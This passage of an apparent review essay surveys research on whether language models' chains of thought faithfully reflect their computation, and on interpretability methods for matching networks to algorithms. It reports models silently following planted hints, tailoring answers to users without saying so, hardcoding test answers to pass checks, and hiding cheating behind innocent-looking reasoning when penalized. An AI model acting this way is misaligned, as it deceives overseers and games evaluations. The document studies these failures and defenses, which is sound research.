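- Completeness: the chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It need not describe every operation in the network.
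- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or the law.

They call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may itself reason badly. The second position seems right, because the lucky rule's record accurately describes a bad method. Soundness concerns faithfulness to the task, while the other three conditions concern the computation.

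Some researchers use "faithful" to mean only that the reasoning is sound. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) test whether each step in a chain of reasoning follows from the one before. They plant an error in the later steps and have a language model choose between the original and the altered version. In one problem, a right triangle has a side of 7 opposite an angle whose sine is 0.7, so the longest side is 10 and the remaining side is √51. The altered version gives the remaining side as 10. Such a test can catch errors in geometry, but the look-up program's three lines would pass it.

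### A planted answer of 32

Barez and colleagues illustrate causal dependence with the triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Its perimeter is 30 cm. They imagine adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. The model might work out the 13 as before, copy the false sum into its last step and answer 32, without mentioning the hint. The table applies the four conditions to this response and to some other possible responses.

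| Response | Relevance | Dependence | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hint, works through the steps and answers 30 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Works out the 13, silently copies the false sum and answers 32 | Broken: the 13 could be 14 | Broken: the hint decided | Broken: no mention of the hint | Broken: the sum is 30 |
| Writes only that it is using the sum given in the question, and answers 32 | Met | Met | Met | Broken |
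| Gives the longest side as 16, later uses 13 and answers 30 | Broken: the 16 had no effect | Can be met | Broken: no mention of the correction | Broken |
| Remembers that this triangle's perimeter is 30, but writes out the textbook method | Can be met | Can be met | Broken: no mention of the memory | Met |

The third response is the most useful of the wrong ones because a reader can see at once where the 32 came from. In the last response, the model may use both its memory and its written steps. Networks often have several ways of reaching the same result, and a chain of thought usually describes only one. Researchers found this by looking inside a model as it added 36 and 59.

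### Direct and mediated effects

In the second response, the copied line, "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", may well cause the model to answer 32, but the table doesn't show whether it does. If it does, the hint affected the answer through a written step, even though the chain never mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes with causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing an influence into the part that passes through an intermediate stage and the part that bypasses it. Let q be the original question and c the chain that the model writes for it. Let q′ be the question with the hint and c′ the chain that the model writes for that. An experimenter can combine either question with either chain and measure p, the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

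direct effect = p(q′, c) − p(q, c)

mediated effect = p(q, c′) − p(q, c)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the original chain. To measure the mediated effect, the experimenter leaves out the hint but supplies the chain the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the model answers 32 with probability 1% given the original question and chain, 11% with only the hint added, and 81% with only the chain replaced. The direct effect is then 10 percentage points and the mediated effect is 80.

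Zaman and Srivastava applied these formulas to chains that did not mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the mediated effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the mediated effect when the answer appeared in a tag attached to the question, and usually smaller when black squares marked the suggested option. By contrast, the chains that a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, wrote after seeing the tag made the tagged answer less likely.

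These chains therefore had a real effect on the answers. But a reader would still not have learned about the professor.

### Faithfulness as a flow of information

An ideal chain would leave no direct effect at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithfulness in this way: the question may influence the answer only through the chain. In symbols,

p(answer | question, chain) = p(answer | chain).

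Once the chain is fixed, changing the question should make no difference. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split the idea into three requirements for a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the chain must leave little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so someone who has read the chain must learn almost nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt.
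- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose the chain stops after finding that the sides are 5, 12 and 13, and the model then answers 30 without the hint and 32 with it. If half the prompts contain the hint, the two answers are equally likely to a reader who sees only the chain, and that reader has one bit of uncertainty, which reading the prompt would remove. H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) are therefore both 1 bit, so the chain is neither sufficient nor complete.

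Suppose the chain always includes the final sum, either "= 30" or "= 32". The chain then determines the answer and the prompt adds nothing further, so both quantities are zero. If editing the sum also changes the answer, the chain meets all three requirements, even though it still doesn't disclose the hint. "Completeness" here is weaker than Barez and colleagues' condition of the same name, because it requires the hint's effect to pass through the chain but doesn't require the chain to show where that effect came from.

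Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for ordinary text, so Jia and colleagues estimate them. For sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate model and measure how uncertain its prediction of the answer is. For the other two quantities, they measure how strongly small changes to the network's representation of each token would affect the answer, and compare the prompt's share with the chain's. They also try hiding the prompt or the chain from the model as it answers.

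They checked these measures on two models whose answers a hint had changed. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty measure and both sensitivity measures ranked Qwen higher, as expected, but the necessity measure, which hides the chain, ranked DeepSeek higher. This is weak evidence for the measures, since even a useless one has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

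### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced planted hints in 2023, and most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on some version of their test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

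In the best-known results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* used the same six types of hint on 12 newer open-weight models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

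Part of the difference from 2025 may come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Lie to Me* also reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and infers that the models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, users who see only the final answer miss many of the acknowledgements.

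In these tests, the hint appears in the user's message. A model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and search results, any of which may influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) tested 15 newer downloadable models on questions that call for judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They supplied evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email thread, from which the model had to infer the views.

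A chain counted as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so a passing mention of the user's views was not enough. Every model was less open when the evidence came through a tool rather than a user message, and less open when it had to infer the user's views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in openness between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

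Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model tailors its answer silently:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the user's views × (1 − share of those whose chains record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning chains for 60% of those answers record the decision to do so, then 20% of all answers are tailored to the user without the chain recording it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between messages and tools.

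This trend is harder to follow in the leading commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish five indicators, including scores on a set of faithfulness tests. They found that each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, but none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published all five. The companies rely mainly on private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

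### Deleting, corrupting and unlearning steps

The hint test checks whether a chain discloses one known influence. Researchers edit the chain to find out whether the model uses the steps it writes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023. After the model writes a chain, the experimenter deletes a step, inserts an error, cuts the chain short or replaces all of it with dots, then has the model answer from the edited chain.

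In the triangle problem, the experimenter might change the 13 to 14. If the answer becomes 31, the model used the written number. If the answer is still 30, the model may have ignored the number, or noticed the error and worked out the side again. Deleting a step can also make it look unused when the model relied on it, because the model may be able to reconstruct it.

A changed answer also does not prove that the words in the chain mattered. An edited chain may look unlike anything the model would write, and Barez and colleagues warn that the model may then behave unpredictably. Its answer could change because the text is strange, even if the missing step was unimportant. Replacing a chain with dots also removes the extra computation that the network performs at each token. Some networks solve more problems when they can produce meaningless filler before answering, and maze solvers trained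 on traces from the wrong maze also improved.

A test by Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) leaves the text alone and alters the network. For the triangle, it would go as follows:

1. Ask for the perimeter without letting the model write a chain. Continue only if it gives the same answer as it did with one.
2. Choose a step from the chain, such as "the square root of 169 is 13".
3. Adjust the network's weights to make that step less likely, while keeping its other behaviour as stable as possible. Researchers call this unlearning.
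4. Ask for the perimeter again, still without a chain. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful.

This test shows whether the model relies on the knowledge that the step expresses. It doesn't show whether the model uses the step after writing it, because the model answers without a chain. Zaman and Srivastava also apply the test leniently, counting a whole chain as faithful if any one of its steps passes.

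### Whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava used these other tests to challenge the hint test. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. They then replaced each failed chain with a single "...". The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and type of hint. In the same model, at least half of the failed chains they could check by unlearning had a faithful step. They conclude that the hint test often counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network performs many operations at once, so any short account in words has to leave some out.

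The language model used to spot mentions of the hint missed about two thirds of them, so some chains marked as failed had actually passed. But the two comparisons led to the same conclusion when they were repeated using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model's figure reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while for tags and black squares the small models' figures barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that the models leave the hint out for brevity, and argue that occasional chance mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But a model that independently mentioned a hint 10% of the time would mention it at least once in 16 tries with probability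 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. At a rate of 0.1%, the probability would be under 2%. Chance mentions at different rates could therefore produce both curves. Users also normally see only one chain, so the figure for 16 chains doesn't show how often they would see the hint mentioned.

The tests disagree largely because they measure different conditions. A chain can fail the hint test because it omits a cause of the answer, yet pass a deletion test because the steps it does include affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission does not mean the whole chain is made up. However, a hint that changes the answer is a critical factor, so leaving it out still breaks Barez and colleagues' completeness condition. Such omissions matter to a bank checking whether an applicant's surname influenced a refusal, because the chain might not mention the surname even if it did.

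### Tasks that need written steps

Models can also easily fail faithfulness tests that use hints, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. On a long problem, the answer may depend on intermediate results the model has written down. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is more likely to help produce the answer on hard tasks, and propose measuring faithfulness task by task.

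Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarizes experiments by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues in which models' answers were often independent of the chain of thought, and only short stretches of the chain influenced them. The influence was stronger on problems that required more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Large models without such training tended to reach answers without using their chains.

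Models differ in which tasks they need written steps for, and newer models need them for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in which OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also says that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still describes the model's chains of thought as legible and informative. A finding that one model needs written steps for a certain kind of problem may therefore not hold for the next model.

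### How a model learns to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks from scratch to see when they start to ignore their own steps. Each training example has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers randomly altered some of the numbers in the problems and steps but left the answers as they were. A training example might therefore read:

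2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96

A network that works from the written step would answer 21 here, since 40 − 19 = 21, while one that works directly from the problem would answer 96. The researchers call these methods stepwise and skip-step reasoning. If the training data contain no errors, both methods always give the right answer, so the data favour neither. Even so, the networks learned to use the written step.

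Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, since working from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed to work from the problem. They tested this explanation with longer problems that took three operations, and the steps had to contain more errors before the networks began to skip them.

The networks changed sharply beyond a certain level of error. When 1% of problems and 10% of steps contained errors, the problem was the better guide to the answer. Over a single training run, the network first learned to use the step, then became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and finally ignored the step. Throughout, it kept getting better at predicting its training data. When 10% of problems and 10% of steps contained errors, the network ended training at the uncertain stage. When 10% of problems and only 1% of steps contained errors, it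 kept using the step.

People's worked solutions also contain mistakes followed by correct answers, so training on them may give large models the same incentive. But the networks in the study had only three layers and learned only by predicting text, whereas developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. The study identifies a way for unfaithful reasoning to arise, but doesn't show how much of the unfaithful reasoning in large models arises this way.

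### Training the answer to pass through the steps

An obvious remedy is to penalize a model when its chain reveals bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which this backfired: the models learned to write innocent-looking chains and went on cheating. Jia and colleagues therefore leave the rewards alone and change how the network learns from them. They tried four methods:

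- Hide the prompt from the answer tokens while calculating how to adjust the weights.
- Leave that calculation unchanged, but stop it from strengthening direct links between the answer and the prompt.
- Let only the computation at the chain's tokens adjust the weights.
- Disturb the network's representation of the prompt, so that shortcuts from prompt to answer become less reliable.

One experiment used arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small model learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the hints much more often. Learning only from the tokens in its chain of thought also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong.

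In another experiment, the models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected answers in a table, much like the look-up program. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary training, the chain described a general search for bugs and almost never showed the table. The table often appeared in the chain under every method except the second, which only blocks the strengthening of direct links. The models still cheated under every method, but with the table in the chain, a reader had a much better chance of noticing.

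In the most encouraging result, Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems, letting it learn only from the tokens in its chain of thought, and then tested it with wrong hints, which it had not seen in training. The model followed the hints about as often as a conventionally trained model did, but when it followed one, the hint appeared in its chain of thought about 90% of the time. Its accuracy without hints did not fall.

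Wang, Yao and colleagues combine training with a restriction on the finished model. In terms of the triangle, their training data contain four kinds of example:

| Question | Chain | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct, ending in 30 | 30 |
| Original | Altered to lead to 32 | 32 |
| With a misleading hint | Correct, ending in 30 | 30 |
| Blank | Correct, ending in 30 | 30 |

The model learns to write reasoning chains only from examples like the one in the top row. The other examples teach it only which answer to give, so it isn't trained to write false steps. When the trained model generates its answer, the software also blocks the answer tokens from using the question directly. Across three models and four sets of questions, faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher in relative terms than with the best competing methods, and accuracy stayed competitive.

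Some of that gain is unsurprising, because one of the tests replaces the model's chain with an altered one, as the training does. The method also has a drawback. The model that wrote 16 and then used 13 was unfaithful to its chain, but it got the perimeter right. A model that has learned to answer 32 whenever its chain leads to 32 will be less likely to recover from such a mistake.

Even when access to the question is blocked, the model's answer can draw on internal states that the network formed at each token of the chain while the question was still in view. A hint could reach the answer this way without appearing in the text, and a reader could discover it only by examining those states. Wang, Yao and colleagues count this as influence through the chain. They also tried to close this route by removing the question before the model answered, but this lowered both accuracy and faithfulness.

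## Matching a network's internal computation to an algorithm

Examining a network's internal states helps only if someone can work out what they represent. An engineer who tests the Euclid program knows which memory cell holds the remainder, and can overwrite the 12 there with an 8. A network has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers in each layer. Anyone who claims that the network runs Euclid's algorithm has to identify which of those numbers act as the remainder, and then show that changing them has the same effect as changing the remainder in the algorithm.

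### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires an algorithm, written as a set of variables that depend on one another, and a map that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks from the inside, defines the algorithm as an abstraction of the network under that map if the two give the same output whenever we replace a variable's value in the algorithm, and the matching state in the network, with those from another input.

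An engineer could write any numbers at all into a network, but most would leave it in a state that no real input produces. Researchers therefore usually take the new values from a second run. They call this swap an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, the source. Record the variable's value in the algorithm and the matching part of the network's state.
2. Run both on another input, the base, but insert the recorded values partway through.
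3. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree:

accuracy = swaps with matching outputs ÷ all swaps tried

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. But the score always depends on how the algorithm is mapped onto the network. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an algorithm can be called a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment between the two.

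### A network that adds three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without error. One hypothesis is that the model first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z.

Let the base be 2 + 3 + 4 and the source 7 + 1 + 5. For the source, P is 8, so after the swap the algorithm's output is 8 + 4 = 12. If the network also answers 12, the swap supports the hypothesis. Other answers would support other hypotheses:

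| What the swapped part of the network holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| X alone | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| X + Y | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| X + Y + Z | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the right part of the network. A variable may be spread across many neurons, so the method rotates the coordinates of the network's state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to maximize how often the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts.

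The researchers did this at each of the network's 12 layers, swapping 256 coordinates out of several thousand. Up to layer 4 they could locate X, Y and Z separately, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers, every partial sum was an imperfect match. X + Y matched best, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but cannot yet use Z.

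The total scored 100% at every layer, but this does not show that the early layers had already added the numbers. The 256 coordinates could hold X, Y and Z separately, and swapping all three would also produce the source's answer. A hypothesis that specifies no intermediate steps can get a perfect score this way, so a high score is weak evidence unless the hypothesis could easily have failed.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore also count the inputs for which a hypothesis specifies an intermediate step. They let the algorithm vary between inputs, so the network might add X and Y first for some and Y and Z first for others. These combined hypotheses covered more inputs at every level of accuracy than any single algorithm did.

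### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also study a network without an algorithm in mind. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from "features", each of which responds to a recognisable kind of input, and measured how strongly each feature contributed to later ones.

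They found two parallel paths. One is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other is exact but handles only the last digits, looking up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This method works, but it does not match the computation that the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

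Barez and colleagues class this kind of failure as an omission, in which the account is "lossy, not false". That seems too mild here, because the model left out its look-up of the last digits and also described carrying a 1, a step the researchers did not find. Their tracing covers only part of the computation, so they cannot rule out that something like a carry also takes place.

The model explained its answer only after giving it, so it was more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers than a pupil thinking aloud. The case does not show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be equally wrong.

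### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have come much closer to a complete account of some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer network trained on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network had learned a trigonometric method:

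1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
2. Multiply and combine these values to get the point for a + b, using rules such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is exactly 1 when c is the right remainder and lower for every other c.

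With only one value of k, some wrong answer always scores about 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network used five values of k and added up the scores, so a wrong answer that nearly tied for one value scored lower for the others. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five values made its answers worse, and removing everything else did no harm.

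Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that not all networks do modular addition this way. They trained similar networks, some with a small change in design, and some of the networks took the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding the two angles. Pairs of numbers whose sums have the same remainder all have midpoints on one line through the centre, so later parts of the network can determine the answer from which line the midpoint is on.

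Zhong's team called this method the "pizza" and the original one the "clock". Researchers can tell the two apart from a network's output scores alone, because the pizza works less well when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which line it is on. A pizza network's scores therefore depend on the difference between a and b, while a clock network's do not. Some networks ran several methods at once.

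Two networks can thus give the same answers by different methods, as the Euclid and look-up programs do, even when trained on the same data. How different the methods are depends on how abstractly they are described. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of one more abstract algorithm.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In all these cases the researchers looked for simple correspondences, such as a rotation or a sine wave. The definition of causal abstraction does not require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy on swaps. The theorem has five assumptions:

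- The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct state, the state identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then assign to each state the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, whether or not the network ever computed it. After a swap, the map can translate back into a state that makes the rest of the network give the required output, because the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map then acts as a kind of look-up table, performing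 the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be found. They trained small networks to take two pairs of inputs and output "true" if the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations as maps, algorithms that compare the pairs separately matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. This difference between layers disappeared when the researchers used a neural network as the map, so it may not show where the comparison takes place. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

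A second experiment used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. In this respect the experiment is more worrying than the proof, because the theorem does not cover these untrained models, which don't satisfy its fifth assumption.

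The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. For one algorithm in the first experiment, which begins by copying an input, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map network was too small for it. Accuracy was also low when they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, though a map that had captured a general rule about word order should have worked on new names.

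### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler operations, including:

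- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to the intermediate operations. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy on swaps, including some for each algorithm. They also searched in the other direction, starting from parts of the network that could compute the function alone. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Most of these explanations conflict, because they attribute different operations to the network or put the same operation in different places.

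When the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation.

Redundancy is a likely reason. A network with spare neurons may compute "A or B" in two places, and an explanation can then use either. Training a network to compute several functions at once leaves fewer neurons spare, and the number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues added functions, up to about four. Large language models compute many functions, so they may have fewer explanations for each than these experiments suggest. But the researchers still found 3,209 parts of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, that could each do the work of its last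 layers.

Whether it matters that two explanations pass every test depends on what they are for. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour can use any explanation that works reliably. A court that wants to know whether an applicant's surname led to a refusal cannot settle the question if only one of the two explanations includes the surname.

### Overlapping features

Even where there is one right description, it may be hard to find if the network stores several concepts in the same neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

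| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one of the three concepts is present at a time, later layers can distinguish them. But swapping the first neuron's value disturbs all three. Rotating the coordinates does not give each concept its own axis, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions.

For years this was the usual explanation for neurons that seemed to have unrelated functions, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find the original examples and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper argues that flaws in the classifier's design and weak research tools made its neurons look more muddled than they were. After ordinary improvements to the design, with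 no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and estimates that about 90% of these responses have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other researchers have reached similar views. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to steer language models about as well as trained methods, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. If neurons are natural units, researchers can use the simplest possible maps and avoid much of the trouble that Sutter and colleagues describe. They would still need to find out how the network uses those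 neurons, because a list of what each neuron responds to is not an algorithm.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the maps. In their experiment with names, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while complex maps scored near 100% throughout. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify restricting the maps to rotations, since some networks may store information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Any restriction assumes something about how the network represents things, which is part of the question.

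Comparing a network with one that has learned nothing is a useful safeguard under any restriction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

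Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that such estimates have a definite target. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is the extent to which the explanation's intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's over a given set of inputs. Euclid's algorithm is therefore a behaviourally faithful explanation of the look-up program but not an explanatorily faithful one.

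The definition is not enough on its own, because deciding whether values "closely match" again requires a map. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that explaining something involves compressing it, which means describing it in fewer words or symbols while still being able to predict it. This gives a principled reason to reject the maps in Sutter's theorem, because if the map counts as part of the explanation, a map that stores a separate entry for every input compresses nothing.

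In a companion paper, they propose judging explanations by fit and also by virtues that philosophers look for in scientific theories, including simplicity and the ability to unify different facts. The clock account of modular addition does well on these criteria because a few lines of trigonometry predict the network's answers on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, which parts of the network matter, and what happens when someone removes them. The virtues help less with the exclusive-or networks, where Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. They doubt that using one more neuron than a rival is a good reason to reject an explanation.

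Another approach is to train networks that leave less room for rival explanations. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one task, the model had to end a string in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The researchers could follow the whole process. One part of the network detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later one copied the type to the end of the string. The parts responsible for such tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar predictive ability.

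Sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so companies have little reason to use them in products. Ordinary models may already be sparser in practice than they look. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

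### From complete accounts to practical tools

Complete accounts are still rare even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (2026), by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, the group failed to reach the same understanding of a network with 432 weights.

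A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, and two of the largest teams in the field have turned to other goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

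The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

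## Proven limits on explanation and on human-like reasoning

Anthropic's monitors may become reliable as researchers improve them. No tool can achieve some other goals, and theorems can show which ones. But a theorem applies only to the goal it defines, which is often narrower than its name suggests.

### No general test of what programs do

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. A semantic property depends on a program's behaviour, not its text. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) gives the example of whether a program always stops. Whether a program's text contains a loop is not a semantic property. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that could read any program, along with a description of what it computes, and always determine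 correctly whether the two match.

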